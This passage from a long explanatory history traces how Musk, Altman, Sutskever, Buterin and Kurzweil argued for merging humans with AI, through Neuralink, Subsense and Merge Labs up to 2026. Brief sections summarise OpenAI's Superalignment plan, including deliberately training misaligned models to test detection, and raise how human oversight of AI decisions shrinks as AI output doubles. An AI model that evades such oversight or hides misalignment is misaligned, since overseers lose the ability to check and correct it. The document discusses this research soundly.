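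She also told Horgan, in an interview in *Who Wants to Be a Cyborg?*, that if microchips can't support conscious experience, people can replace only so much of their brains before they stop being conscious. AI would face no such limit, so it could outthink anyone who wanted to remain conscious, however good implants became.

Whether the person survives is a separate question from whether the AI is safe. A copy that isn't Jake might treat everyone kindly, and someone who survived the operation might still be connected to a dangerous system. But Musk and Kurzweil recommended merging partly to give people a future, and on some of these theories the people who merged wouldn't survive.

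Russell was less worried than most critics about the hardware. He pointed out that the brain quickly learns to work a robot arm or make sense of the signals from a cochlear implant. He thought it might similarly learn to use extra memory, even if no one understood how. He objected to the situation that would make such devices necessary. If people need brain surgery just to survive their own technology, he wrote, "perhaps we've made a mistake somewhere along the line."

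Musk might agree that it was a mistake but reply that he had tried to prevent it and nobody had listened. But Russell wanted engineers to change how they built AI, not to give up on it. Instead of machines that pursue a fixed objective, he wanted them to build ones that remain unsure what people want and accept correction. Nobody has shown that this would work for a superintelligence, but it at least addresses what the AI is trying to do. Musk left this option out in 2017 when he compared merging with the alternatives.

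## Merger talk while the leaders built frontier AI, 2018 to 2024

Hyperdimensional remarks that Altman thinks the merge is inevitable, "or at least he did in 2017." The aside reflects a common impression that technology leaders stopped talking about merger once they were building frontier AI, the most capable systems of their day.

The impression fits Altman's published plans fairly well, but it fits Musk less well. He left OpenAI's board in February 2018 and did not launch his own AI company until 2023. For at least the first half of that period, he kept arguing publicly for merging humans with AI.

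### Musk's case for symbiosis, 2018 and 2019

In November 2018 Musk told *Axios on HBO* that people must merge with machines to overcome the "existential threat" of AI, Axios reported. He now compared humans to apes instead of house cats. He said that when humans became much cleverer than other primates, humans pushed them into small corners of the Earth, and that even the jungles where gorillas still live are "sort of like big cages." He did not expect governments to prevent this from happening to people, because he thought regulation was slow and linear while the threat grew exponentially.

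The comparison with gorillas is a poor argument for implants, because gorillas lost their forests to people who wanted the land, and a faster way of talking to people would not have changed that. Musk explained the implant's purpose in terms of power. He wanted "a sort of democratization of intelligence," so that governments and large corporations could not monopolise it in purely digital form. He thought this was about a decade away.

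Neuralink first showed its technology in public on 16 July 2019, at the California Academy of Sciences in San Francisco. The company had about 100 employees, wanted to hire more, and hoped to start human trials by the end of 2020, according to the Los Angeles Times (2019). "Even in a benign AI scenario," Musk said in his opening, "we will be left behind," as The Rooster quoted him. This reason for merging concerns whether people would still matter, so it would apply even if alignment were solved and AI threatened nobody.

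That evening he also promised a "well-aligned future," which Dezeen's *Elon Musk's Neuralink implant will "merge" humans with AI* interpreted as one with less existential risk. The promise rests on the assumption that a fast link would align an AI with its user, which niplav and Shulman later disputed.

Musk assured the audience that symbiosis was "not a mandatory thing," according to Inverse's *Neuralink*. But by his own account, anyone who declined it would be left behind. Neuralink's president, Max Hodak, more usefully promised that apps for the device could not rely on advertising. Altman had complained in 2017 about software that follows people everywhere while working for somebody else. Hodak's rule would keep ad-funded apps, one example of such software, out of the brain as long as Neuralink followed it.

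### Neuralink's medical turn

Musk had planned since 2017 to start with patients, and over the next two years the company gave them more space in its public case. In 2019 he set out the order: first "a bunch of brain-related diseases," then the well-aligned future, and ultimately symbiosis (quoted in Cuthbertson, 2020, *Neuralink event as it happened*).

At Neuralink's next demonstration, on 28 August 2020, Musk defined the goal more narrowly. He said the company would "solve important brain and spine problems" with a device that looked and felt normal, according to *Neuralink broadcast* (2020), a transcript of the event. But he also argued that evening that "AI symbiosis" would leave the world's future under "the combined will of the people of Earth," as quoted in CleanTechnica's *Our Future Will Be Controlled By “Combined Will Of The People* (2020). Dawn's *Musk shows off merging of brains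 and machines* (2020) reported that he called the project important "from an existential threat standpoint." Earlier that year he had said that implants might make human language obsolete in as little as five years, which did not happen.

In April 2021 Neuralink released a video of a macaque playing Pong with its mind, using a chip on each side of its brain. In June Musk tweeted that the company's first product would let a paralysed person use a smartphone faster than someone using their thumbs, as Euronews (2021) reported. Ordinary phone typing carries about 1.2 to 1.9 bits per second. Beating that would help a paralysed person a great deal, but it would be a very small start towards merger, since Musk wanted an improvement of many orders of magnitude.

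When Neuralink raised $205 million in July 2021, SWFI's *Vy Capital Leads Series C Round in Neuralink Corp* (2021) described its device as "intended for therapeutic use in patients." Euronews still listed fusing humankind with AI among the company's aims, after treating Alzheimer's disease, dementia and spinal cord injuries. Human trials took much longer to begin than Musk had hoped, and Neuralink did not implant its device in a first patient until January 2024.

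### Musk's curious AI

In March 2023 Musk signed an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in the development of the most advanced AI. In April he said he would build "TruthGPT" to rival Google's and Microsoft's chatbots and seek the truth about the universe, according to Silicon UK's *Elon Musk Launches AI Startup xAI* (2023). In July he launched xAI, which he said was "definitely in competition" with OpenAI, as McBride and Metz (2023) reported in *Elon Musk asks why there’s no ‘massive evidence of aliens’*.

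On 12 July, Elon Musk explained how xAI would make AI safe in a Twitter audio discussion with two members of Congress. The company would make its system "maximally curious" instead of directly programming morality into it. Musk said an AI trying to understand the universe "is going to be pro-humanity," according to TIME.

Musk was now at least addressing what goals an AI should have, but his proposal is not very reassuring. A curious AI would presumably spare people because they are interesting, but people also find chimpanzees interesting and have kept them in cages to study them. In 2018, Musk had used caged chimpanzees to illustrate what might happen to humanity.

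Musk's new company was also hard to reconcile with his other fear, of a race for power. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, had written in April that another major developer would probably increase the competitive pressure to cut corners on safety. Musk could answer that several competing laboratories are better than a monopoly, which had been his argument for OpenAI in 2015.

### Altman's plans at OpenAI

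Altman became OpenAI's chief executive in 2019, as *A peek into the future as Sam Altman sees it* (2023) notes. Two years later, his essay *Moore's Law for Everything* predicted that AI would do more and more of people's work and that power would shift from labour to capital. According to a summary by nishio, also titled *Moore's Law for Everything*, Altman thought that nobody could stop this revolution and that the price of many kinds of labour would fall towards zero. He wanted governments to tax companies and land and share out the proceeds, whereas in "The Merge" he had concluded from a similar premise that people should merge with machines.

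The essay is weak evidence of a change of mind because it is about money. Someone with views on land tax can still think that merging is humanity's best hope.

OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, which Altman wrote in February 2023, is much better evidence. It deals directly with the two dangers of AGI that had worried Musk in 2017. Altman wrote that a misaligned superintelligence could cause grievous harm, and so could an autocratic regime with a decisive lead in the technology. He proposed releasing increasingly powerful systems gradually, developing better alignment techniques, submitting to outside audits, and holding a global conversation about who should govern AI and share its benefits. He didn't mention implants, uploading or a merge.

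Altman kept one word from his 2017 essay, "The Merge," when he wrote that a gradual transition "allows for society and AI to co-evolve." In the essay, co-evolution was the first phase of humans and machines becoming one. Here it meant giving institutions time to adapt and people time to work out what they wanted while the stakes were still low.

Altman had also said in 2017 that people could merge by becoming close friends with a chatbot. By that definition, OpenAI had offered the public a way to merge since it released ChatGPT in November 2022. His 2023 plans therefore kept part of what he had once counted as merging, though they dropped the electrodes and the talk of two species at war.

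OpenAI's most detailed plan for superintelligence followed in July. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led the new team, started from much the same gap between humans and AI that had troubled Musk. Developers trained chatbots partly by having people judge their answers, but people would not be able to judge the work of a system much cleverer than they are. Sutskever and Leike wanted to automate this supervision, whereas Musk wanted to speed up humans.

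They planned to build an AI about as good at alignment research as a human, and then run it on a vast scale. To get there they would:

- use AI systems to help people evaluate other AI systems on tasks too hard to judge unaided, and study how the training carries over to tasks that nobody can check;
- search automatically for bad behaviour, and for warning signs inside the model;
- train some models to be misaligned on purpose, to find out whether these methods would catch them.

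They gave themselves four years and called the problem "fundamentally a machine learning problem," which left little room for an approach that required neurosurgery. Their plan only partly avoided the circularity Shulman described, because the first automated researcher has to be aligned before anyone can trust its work. They hoped to manage this by working at roughly human level, where people can still check the results.

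OpenAI promised the team 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then. About six people familiar with the team's work told Fortune (2024) that it never received anything close to that. One said nobody had told the team whether the promise meant 20 percent a year or 5 percent a year for four years.

### Two people who still argued for merging

Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and a leader of its Superalignment team, was still open to merging with AI. In October 2023 he told MIT Technology Review that once people had dealt with the danger of rogue AI, many might "choose to become part AI," and that he might be one of them, according to Business Today's *OpenAI cofounder says humans might become part AI when superintelligent machines rise* (2023). He expected only the most daring to try it at first.

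Much like Altman in 2015, Sutskever puts safety first and merging afterwards. Since the AI is already under control by then, the merge is a way for people to keep a role beside machines that he says will "see things that we don't see," rather than a solution to misaligned AI or a hedge against it.

The most complete case for merging as a response to AI risk in these years came from outside the AI companies. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, published "My techno-optimism" in November 2023, ten days after OpenAI's board fired Altman and less than a week after his return. Fortune (2023) described it as a 10,000-word response to a manifesto by the investor Marc Andreessen. Buterin agreed with Andreessen that technology has been enormously good for people but wanted much more caution about AI.

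Buterin came to favour merging by rejecting two other plans. One was to let a single trusted body build superintelligence. He doubted that people would trust any such body. He had run nine small online polls asking whether people would rather have one group monopolise advanced AI or have it delayed for everyone by ten years. A majority chose delay in all nine, and by at least two to one in seven.

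The other plan was for many AIs of similar strength to check one another. Buterin had spent years trying to keep power dispersed within Ethereum, where one piece of software once ran more than 70 percent of the validators, the computers that confirm transactions. Its share fell below 45 percent only because people worked to reduce it. He expected a balance among superintelligent AIs to be even less stable, since the strongest could improve itself and pull away from the rest, and he thought even a lasting balance might leave humans as pets.

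This is a serious problem for Musk's 2017 plan, in which billions of human-AI pairs restrain one another. If Buterin was right about AIs, it's hard to see why the pairs would stay equally powerful.

Buterin proposed starting with ordinary software. Most image generators produce a picture from one instruction, and he preferred tools that let the artist and the AI revise it together. Brain interfaces would come next, cutting the delay between person and machine from seconds to milliseconds. Biological enhancement and perhaps uploading would follow. He thought a person who took part in every step would have less reason to leave the overall planning to the AI, so the AI would be less likely to do something nobody wanted. Because an implant can read from and write to minds, he wanted an open-source movement to lead the work rather than closed companies.

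Buterin also thought his plan might persuade more developers because it offers them something to build, while AI safety advocates mostly tell them to stop.

Buterin argued that people working by hand could not compete with an AI that thinks a thousand times faster than they do. That speed difference also weakens his case for implants. An implant would shorten the time a decision takes to reach the machine, but the person would still have to make the decision. If that takes two seconds, the delay is equivalent to 33 minutes for an AI running at a thousand times human speed. Buterin did not explain what would stop developers from leaving the person out.

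He recommended the path as the most natural way for people to keep some control, but said only that it could be safer. His proposal was therefore a hedge, though more fully worked out than Altman's.

### The statements side by side

| Leader | Date and place | On merger | Offered as the answer to AI risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musk | November 2018, *Axios on HBO* | People must merge with machines; about a decade away | Implants that spread intelligence widely |
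| Musk | July 2019, Neuralink launch | Symbiosis is the ultimate goal, and optional | Implants, after treating brain disease |
| Musk | August 2020, Neuralink demonstration | "AI symbiosis" | Implants that give people collective control |
| Altman | 2021, "Moore's Law for Everything" | No part in the proposals | Taxes on companies and land, for economic risks only |
| Altman | February 2023, "Planning for AGI and beyond" | Absent | Gradual release, alignment research, governance |
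| Sutskever and Leike | July 2023, "Introducing Superalignment" | Absent | AI that helps to align stronger AI |
| Musk | July 2023, xAI launch | No part in the safety plan he described | A "maximally curious" AI |
| Sutskever | October 2023, MIT Technology Review | Many people may choose to become "part AI" | Alignment first |
| Buterin | November 2023, "My techno-optimism" | The path he prefers | Close human control, then brain interfaces |

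The change is sharpest in leaders' safety plans for their own AI laboratories. Altman left merging out of his plan in February 2023, and Musk's plan that July relied on making AI curious. Both had recommended merging in 2016 and 2017, when they were co-chairs of OpenAI, then a small research group with no product.

### Why merger dropped out of the safety plans

The best explanation is that AI developers now had something more practical to try. In 2017 nobody had a system anywhere near general intelligence to align, so implants and training methods were both speculative. By 2023 OpenAI could cite ChatGPT as an early example of a model its developers had made easier to steer. The company could test new methods within weeks, while there was still no way to test a merger.

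Timing was another reason not to rely on implants. In 2018, Musk estimated that symbiosis would take a decade, or until about 2028. Sutskever and Leike thought superintelligence could arrive before 2030. A company that believed both dates would have almost no time to get implants into enough people, so it would need another plan for the first superintelligence. Bryan Johnson had already given up implants at Kernel, partly because they took so long to develop.

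Training replaced merging as the official answer, although no one had shown that it would work on a superintelligence. Sutskever and Leike wrote that they did not yet have a solution, and OpenAI did not give them the computing power it had promised.

Regulation probably explains some of Neuralink's language. An American company needs permission from the Food and Drug Administration before testing a brain implant on people, and the agency weighs the risk of surgery against the likely benefit. A paralysed patient who wants to use a phone makes a much stronger case than a healthy person who wants to keep up with AI. But Musk had planned to treat patients first since at least 2017. Although regulation may have shaped the product, it evidently didn't stop him from talking about existential threats on stage in 2019 and 2020, while the company was preparing for trials. It also has no bearing on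 OpenAI's plans, since OpenAI made no implants.

Merger talk may also have become bad for business. A company selling chatbots to schools and offices might not want its chief executive describing humans as a bootloader for digital intelligence. This is plausible for Altman, but the evidence is circumstantial. Even if OpenAI discouraged such talk, its chief scientist still told a journalist that he might become part AI.

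### A retreat in belief or in public speech?

Musk never withdrew his case for merging. He could believe that a curious AI would spare people and still think they could keep up with it only with an implant. His remarks at xAI's launch show that he no longer relied on merging alone, but not how much he still expected from it.

Altman's actions suggest that he remained interested in merging with AI, though his published plans left it out. In 2018 he signed up with the start-up Nectome to have his brain digitised when he dies, according to Truthdig. He invested in Neuralink in July 2021, the same year as his essay on taxes. Neuralink's *Series C Funding Round Announcement* (2021) listed him as OpenAI's chief executive.

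The strongest evidence comes from the journalist Ashlee Vance, who reported in January 2026, in Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take*, that Altman had been telling him for at least three years about a "secret chase" for a brain-computer interface worn outside the body. The search had therefore begun by about January 2023, a month before "Planning for AGI and beyond." Around September 2024, Vance introduced Altman to the neuroscientist Sumner Norman, with whom Altman later co-founded Merge Labs. Altman also had an ordinary commercial reason to keep quiet about the search, since he was looking for a new kind of device.

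So at least part of the retreat was in public speech. It is much harder to say whether Altman still believed the 2017 argument that humans and AI will fight unless they merge. An investor can back Neuralink without believing that argument, because the company may help paralysed people and make money. Vance reports a single remark about private conversations and does not give Altman's reason for wanting the device. A handful of essays and company plans also cannot establish that Altman never brought up the merge in the many interviews he gave between 2019 and 2024.

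## Kurzweil's The Singularity Is Nearer, 2024

Ray Kurzweil, by then a principal researcher at Google, continued to predict that humans would merge with AI, while OpenAI left a merger out of its plans. In June 2024 he published *The Singularity Is Nearer: When We Merge with AI*, a sequel to his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*. ChatGPT had made his earlier forecasts seem much less eccentric.

Many futurists use "Singularity" for the moment when AI begins to improve itself without help. Kurzweil uses it for the merger of humans with AI, as Nautilus' *Ray Kurzweil Still Lives in Utopia* (2024) points out. By his definition, superintelligent machines would not bring about the Singularity if people remained unaltered.

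Kurzweil, in *The Singularity is Nearer*, gave three main dates:

1. By 2029, an AI will pass a demanding version of the Turing test, in which judges question a machine and some humans by text and try to tell which is which.
2. During the 2030s, people will connect their brains to computers in the cloud.
3. By 2045, the connection will have multiplied human intelligence by millions.

Kurzweil thinks a machine able to pass his test, which he expects by the first date, would already be far better than the best humans in most fields. It would have to hide this from the judges, since solving any maths problem instantly would give it away. A New York Times review excerpted in Capital Spectator's *Book Bits* (2024) quotes him as expecting AI "better than all humans" at every human skill. In his timetable, superhuman AI therefore arrives before the merger, perhaps by several years.

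### How a brain would connect to the cloud

Kurzweil wants to extend the neocortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, which he sees as a hierarchy. Its lower levels recognise simple patterns, such as the edge of a shape, and its upper levels handle abstractions. Human ancestors gained extra neocortex about two million years ago, and he thinks people can now add more outside the skull, according to notes on the book by the blogger Wink. The plan runs roughly like this:

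1. Nanobots enter the bloodstream and reach the brain through its capillaries, the smallest blood vessels.
2. They place electrodes among the neurons.
3. They connect the upper levels of the neocortex to the cloud, where computers simulate further layers of neurons.
4. These virtual layers do more abstract thinking than the biological ones can, and Kurzweil counts the result as the person's own thought.
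5. As computing gets cheaper, the virtual part grows and the biological part stays the same.

Kurzweil expects the virtual part to have thousands of times the capacity of the biological part by the time people make this connection, and millions of times by 2045. He estimates that the computing power a dollar buys doubles about every sixteen months, so the ten doublings needed to go from thousands to millions would take a little over thirteen years. Unless people also spend more on computing, the connection has to be working by about 2032 to meet his 2045 date for the Singularity.

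### What exists of it

Nobody has built a nanobot that can do this. The science writer Sam Kean noted in *We Are the Borg*, published in The American Scholar, that Kurzweil calls the procedure "noninvasive" although it involves billions of machines burrowing into the brain. Kurzweil cites existing implants as support, including devices that partly replace the hippocampus. But in the experiment by Roeder and colleagues, people with intact memories gained almost nothing.

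Writing information into the brain is the weakest part of Kurzweil's proposal. In *Aren't you worried about mind control?*, the neural engineer Kozai (2026) compared electrical stimulation to putting a charge on the wires in an office building. People in every office notice that something happened, but they can't tell who sent the message or what it means. When researchers stimulate the part of the brain that handles touch in the hand, one electrode may produce buzzing, another tapping and another a feeling of cold, and the researchers find out which only by asking the person. Electrodes in the visual areas produce spots of light that don't form a picture. A virtual neocortex would have to send back something much harder to specify than a picture, such as the idea behind a proof.

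Kean doubted that brains and AI could understand each other, and cited an example from Kurzweil's own book. When IBM's Watson program beat two champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, viewers could also see its second and third choices. For a clue about an elected body with 736 members, its first choice was the correct answer, the European Parliament, but its third was "universal suffrage." Kurzweil concluded that Watson's way of thinking was quite alien. Kean asked why anyone would expect more than a jumble from plugging a brain into something like that.

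Kurzweil had already answered the objection that nobody understands the brain well enough. In Edge's *The Singularity*, he argued that knowledge of the brain is also growing exponentially, and that the brain is complex but not infinitely so. This is true but incomplete, because exponential trends can grow at very different rates. At the pace Stevenson and Kording found, the number of neurons that researchers can record at once grows only six- or sevenfold in twenty years, while anything that doubles every sixteen months grows more than 30,000-fold.

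His better answer is that he expects engineers to design the interfaces "aided by superhuman AI," which might work out in a few months what the brain's signals mean. Kean replied to a similar claim about new drugs that however good something looks on a computer, somebody still has to test it on living creatures. The same applies to brain interfaces. AI could shorten those tests by proposing fewer bad designs, but nobody can quickly learn whether an implant is safe for ten years.

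### What changed after 2005

Kurzweil kept his two most famous dates. He first forecast human-level AI by 2029 in a 1999 book, when many people thought the idea absurd. As late as 2018, AI experts in one survey expected it around 2060. Language models then moved opinion towards him. The consensus on the forecasting website Metaculus had hovered between the 2040s and the 2050s, but by May 2022 it had moved to 2029, and it later went as early as 2026. Kurzweil joked that this put him among the slow forecasters. In a 2024 interview with Science Friday, he kept the 2029 date but said human-level AI would probably arrive sooner.

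| | 2005 book | 2024 book |
|---|---|---|
| Machine passes the Turing test | 2029 | 2029 |
| Singularity | 2045 | 2045 |
| Most human thinking is nonbiological | 2030s | Late 2030s |
| Computing power doubles | About every year | About every sixteen months |
| Working model of the brain | Mid-2020s | Within about two decades |

Kurzweil reports that a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing in 2023 as in 2005. Doubling every year would have given a factor of about 260,000. He still describes humanity as on schedule. The 2045 date could survive partly because it was never very precise. According to AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015), he seems to have reached it by extending the trend in hardware and guessing how much machine computation would transform society. Progress in brain implants had little influence on his estimate.

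Kurzweil's forecast for modeling the brain slipped furthest. In 2005 he expected brain scanning to help produce an effective model of human intelligence by the mid-2020s, according to the online encyclopedia Knowledge (XXG). In the new book, he writes that computer simulation of the brain in every respect people might care about is up to two decades away, as quoted in Nature's review, *Silicon Valley is cheerleading the prospect of human–AI hybrids* (2024). The two forecasts differ, but both depend on understanding how a brain works.

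That delay didn't affect Kurzweil's first date, because language models learned from text and didn't need a map of the brain. In 2005, he expected the same research to produce both intelligent machines and a way of joining them to people. The interface still needs the neuroscience, so the delay makes his second date less likely. His success in predicting AI is therefore weak evidence that he is right about merging.

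His record outside computing is also worse. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a critical book chapter on him, says that in 2009 he expected technology could return him to a biological age of forty by 2024. TIME's *Ray Kurzweil* says he once thought speech recognition would be the dominant way of writing by 2009. The forecast about aging should worry his supporters more because, like the merger, it concerned the human body.

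### How the book treats danger

The book's roughly twenty-page chapter "Peril" covers AI that pursues the wrong values, terrorists who use AI to design viruses, and nanobots that cause havoc by design or by accident. Nautilus complained that Kurzweil dismisses all of these as unlikely incidents on the way to utopia. He is more serious in the introduction, where he warns that if people fail to meet the challenges, "our very survival is in question." He lists a chain reaction of self-replicating machines among the possible catastrophes, which complicates his plan, since it relies on putting billions of tiny machines into everybody's head.

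In *The Promise and Peril of AI*, an essay adapted from the book, Kurzweil (2024) presented merging with AI as a complication rather than a remedy. Governments have promised to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons. From the 2030s, he wrote, those humans will make decisions partly with nonbiological systems, and by the late 2030s their thinking will be mostly nonbiological. He asked where the human decision would be then. He advised people to concentrate on making AI systems safe and aligned instead of relying on "the unstable distinction between humans and AI."

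This is a large concession. Suppose an officer with a virtual neocortex approves a missile launch. That satisfies the rule that a human must approve it, but if software did nearly all the thinking, the approval is only as trustworthy as the software. Somebody has to align that software before the officer connects to it, which is the circularity that Shulman found in Musk's plan.

Kurzweil favored conventional safeguards. He endorsed the principles from a 2017 conference he attended at Asilomar, California, one of which is that people should be able to find out why an AI system caused harm. He also praised research on "eliciting latent knowledge," which aims to make an AI report everything relevant that it knows, even when people would prefer to hear something else. But he didn't think explanations would be enough. Even if a Go program far better than any human explained its moves, he wrote,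 the best player in the world wouldn't fully understand them without a "cybernetic enhancement." This is the closest he came in the essay to saying that merging would help people supervise AI. He put most of his trust in better government and social institutions.

Nature's reviewer accused Kurzweil of wanting people to embrace technology first and agree on rules for it later. That seems a little unfair, since the essay supports early regulation and discusses the European Union's AI Act. But Kurzweil said that early regulation would inevitably involve mistakes, and he expected restrictions on basic AI capabilities to be very hard to enforce.

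He also repeated his 2005 claim that AI will reflect human values because it will be us, but gave a different reason. In 2005 he pointed to AI inside people's bodies and brains, while in 2024 he pointed to the economy, where people build AI to solve human problems and each step towards superintelligence needs buyers. This version doesn't need nanobots. Kurzweil called the market argument only "hopeful," which is about right, because customers often buy things that work against them, as Altman had found with his phone. Armies are also buyers, and a few paragraphs earlier Kurzweil had warned that military powers have strong incentives to race for superintelligence and may neglect alignment on the way.

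### A forecast without the fear

Musk and Altman recommended merging because they feared that people would otherwise become like house cats to AI or come into conflict with it. Kurzweil sees no comparable threat. He writes that people are "ultimately not in competition with AI," and he expects AI to become an extension of them. In 2017 Altman wanted a merge so that it would be "not us versus AI." Kurzweil used the same phrase in a prediction when he told TWiT's *Beyond AGI*, "It won't be us versus AI."

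The neuroscientist Philip Kennedy, who works on brain interfaces, took the Singularity to mean AI overtaking people. In *Brain-machine interfaces as a challenge to the “moment of singularity”*, Kennedy (2014) argued that a hybrid of human and machine would keep a competitive edge and so prevent that moment from ever occurring. Kurzweil, by contrast, uses the term for the hybrid itself. Kennedy's proposal, made two years before Musk's house cat comparison, is much closer to what Musk wanted.

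The book doesn't present merging with AI as a solution to AI's dangers. Kurzweil thinks merging will end any rivalry between people and AI, but he still expects misuse and misalignment, and he wrote that the new technologies will raise people's intelligence "regardless of our values." His remark that people will enhance their minds quickly enough to adapt to the change slightly suggests merging as a safeguard. But he mainly expects merging to happen because he thinks intelligence has been heading that way since the beginning of the universe.

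Succession is therefore the best fit, in the mild form that Kurzweil and Vinge had both favoured earlier. The book describes a transition from animals with biological brains to "transcendent beings," and Kurzweil insists that nothing will be lost. By contrast, the physicist and neuroscientist Gómez-Marín argued in *The false religion of transhumanism* that Silicon Valley's transhumanists are promoting the self-destruction of humanity for the supposed benefit of a post-human race.

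Kurzweil would answer that the post-humans will be us, because he thinks a copy that behaves exactly like a person is that person. Nature's reviewer rejected this reasoning. Adding virtual neurons gradually, like Schneider's chips, would at least avoid creating a duplicate. But by Kurzweil's figures, the biological part would soon be less than a thousandth of the whole. Anyone who lost the connection after that would lose nearly everything they had come to think with, even though their original brain remained.

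### Kurzweil joins Subsense

In September 2026 Kurzweil became a product and vision adviser to Subsense, a company in Palo Alto, California, that wants to put nanoparticles into the brain through the nose. Its chief executive, Tetiana Aleksandrova, founded it with the entrepreneur Artem Sokolov, and it had raised $17 million by September 2025, according to Neurotech Reports' *Subsense Looks to Nanoparticles as Unique BCI Approach* (2025). A year later it had raised a total of $27 million.

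Oreskovic (2026), in *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup*, reported that a person using the device would inhale charged particles, much as people take allergy medicine from a nasal spray. Magnetic coils in a cap would then control the particles in the brain, either to stimulate neurons in a chosen area or to read their activity. The company showed a non-working mock-up of the cap at the event where it announced Kurzweil's role. Its scientists were testing parts of the system and running some experiments on mice.

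Kurzweil told the audience that phones slow down people's access to AI and that "ultimately, we want to merge" them with the brain. His point about phones is Musk's bandwidth argument without the concern about rogue machines. Subsense (2026), the company's announcement, traced the idea to 2003, when Kurzweil wrote that nanobots would be a significant improvement on surgical implants. But Subsense's particles are much simpler than his nanobots. They don't navigate on their own or connect to the cloud, and they depend mostly on the cap and its software.

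Subsense plans to start with patients, as Neuralink and Kernel did. According to Chowdhry (2026), in *Subsense*, its first target is Parkinson's disease, and a consumer device for communicating and using AI would follow. The Rundown AI's *Ray Kurzweil joins Subsense's push for a brain interface* reports that the company hopes to run clinical pilots between 2027 and 2029.

Even if those pilots go well, Subsense has little time to meet Kurzweil's dates. The two implant companies that Bryan Johnson consulted each needed fifteen years and $300 million to $400 million to bring a device to patients. Subsense was four years old in 2026 and had raised less than a tenth of that amount. At the same pace, it would have a medical product in about 2037, by which time Kurzweil expects most human thinking to be nonbiological. AI may speed up the research, as he hopes, but Aleksandrova was more cautious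 than her new adviser. She said some of his ideas "still belong to the future" and that her company had to find out which parts it could begin to build.

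## Altman's return to the subject and Merge Labs, 2025 and 2026

Sam Altman returned to the idea of merging in June 2025 in *The Gentle Singularity*, an essay meant to reassure people. He wrote that "the takeoff has started" and that humanity was close to building superintelligence, but he expected the 2030s to feel familiar in the ways that matter most, with people still loving their families and swimming in lakes. Living through the change would feel "impressive but manageable" because "the merge happens slowly."

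Altman didn't define the merge this time, but he seems to have meant that people would rely more and more on AI and that some of them would later connect their brains to it. He imagined that "true high-bandwidth brain-computer interfaces" might exist by about 2035. Many people would then go on living much as before, while at least some would "plug in." In 2017 he had thought that humans and AI would fight unless they merged, but now he treated merging as a personal choice.

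### A calmer argument than in 2017

In his 2017 essay, Altman warned that double exponential functions "get away from you fast." By 2025 he found exponential growth reassuring, writing that it "always looks vertical looking forward and flat going backwards." This is true of anything that doubles at a steady rate. If AI capability doubles every year, the next year's gain always equals everything achieved so far, so every year looks equally dramatic in advance.

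People may not cope equally well every year, because their own abilities don't double. Suppose a supervisor can check ten of an AI's decisions a day. If the AI makes ten, she checks them all, but after that number doubles ten times, she checks about one in a thousand. Altman also described AI's help with AI research as a "larval version of recursive self-improvement," which suggests that the doublings may speed up.

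He also no longer described humans and AI as two species competing for dominance. In 2017 he wanted them to form one team whose members all cared about one another. In the new essay he wrote that people have a "curious advantage" over AI, which is that they care about other people and "don't care very much about machines." He was explaining why people would still find things to do for each other, but this differs from the team he had hoped for, in which humans would care about AI too.

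Altman discussed alignment separately from merging. He suggested that the best path might be to solve alignment first, then make superintelligence cheap and widely available without letting any person, company or country hold too much of it. These steps address the two dangers Musk described in 2017, rogue AI and monopoly, and neither step involves brain interfaces. As in 2015, Altman treated merging as something for people to work out once AI was safe.

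Altman's example of misaligned AI was the social media feed, which detects what users want in the next minute and exploits it in ways that work against what they want in the long run. In 2017 he had cited such feeds as evidence that the merge had begun.

Even a sympathetic reader noticed that Altman was trying to calm people down. Faster, Please's *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public* called him "hardly a disinterested observer" and read the essay as an attempt to persuade as well as inform. The AI commentator Zvi, in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, thanked Altman for sharing his thoughts but objected that he was trying to convince people everything would be fine when, in Zvi's view, by default it would not be.

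### The founding of Merge Labs

In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that Altman was helping to start a brain-interface company called Merge Labs. *Altman backs Merge Labs to take on Musk's Neuralink*, Gao and Wang's summary of the report, said that the company wanted a valuation of about $850 million and that up to $250 million would probably come from OpenAI's venture arm. Altman would be a co-founder but would not run the company day to day or invest his own money. Engadget's *OpenAI and Sam Altman are reportedly creating a startup rival* traced the name to "the merge," the term Altman had used in 2017.

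Altman confirmed his interest that month at a dinner with reporters in San Francisco. He called neural interfaces "a cool idea" and said he would like to "think something and have ChatGPT respond to it," according to Axios' *Sam Altman* (2025). He said the company would probably be separate from OpenAI, though he had not settled its structure. He also predicted that billions of people a day would soon be talking to ChatGPT, which gave him a commercial reason to want a faster way to communicate with it.

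Merge Labs launched on 15 January 2026 with $252 million in seed funding from investors including OpenAI, Bain Capital and Gabe Newell, head of the games company Valve. Among American brain-interface companies, only Neuralink had raised more, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman raises $252 million for brain computer interface venture*. OpenAI did not disclose the terms of its investment, but TechInformed relayed press reports that the round valued Merge Labs at roughly $850 million. If that figure includes the new money, the investors bought about 30 percent of the company, which had about two dozen employees and no product.

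Three of the six co-founders, Altman, Alex Blania and Sandro Herbig, are entrepreneurs who already knew one another. Blania runs World, a project to verify people's identities that Altman has backed heavily, and Herbig works on it with him. The other three are scientists. Mikhail Shapiro is a professor at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech), and his recruitment had been rumoured since the autumn (Buntz, 2025, *Altman’s rumored brain interface startup chases thought-to-ChatGPT dreams*). Tyson Aflalo and Sumner Norman had co-founded Forest Neurotech, a non-profit that builds ultrasound devices for imaging the brain.

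Blania told Core Memory that he, Altman and Herbig had first interviewed "every kind of scientist you can imagine" and decided that no existing approach would meet their goals. Bryan Johnson had reached a similar conclusion about implants and turned to devices that only measure brain activity. The founders of Merge Labs also want to send signals to the brain, and they hope to reach most of it.

### How the interface is supposed to work

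Electrodes detect only nearby neurons, and even the most ambitious implants reach just a few millimetres into the brain. Pushing them deeper risks damaging tissue and causing scars that weaken the signal. Ultrasound passes through many centimetres of soft tissue and returns as echoes, which doctors use to see a baby in the womb. Norman told Core Memory that it can cover large parts of the brain, perhaps all of it, and still show details as small as a tenth of a millimetre.

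It is difficult to get that depth and that detail together. Ultrasound normally can't separate two objects closer than about one wavelength, and the wavelength depends on the frequency:

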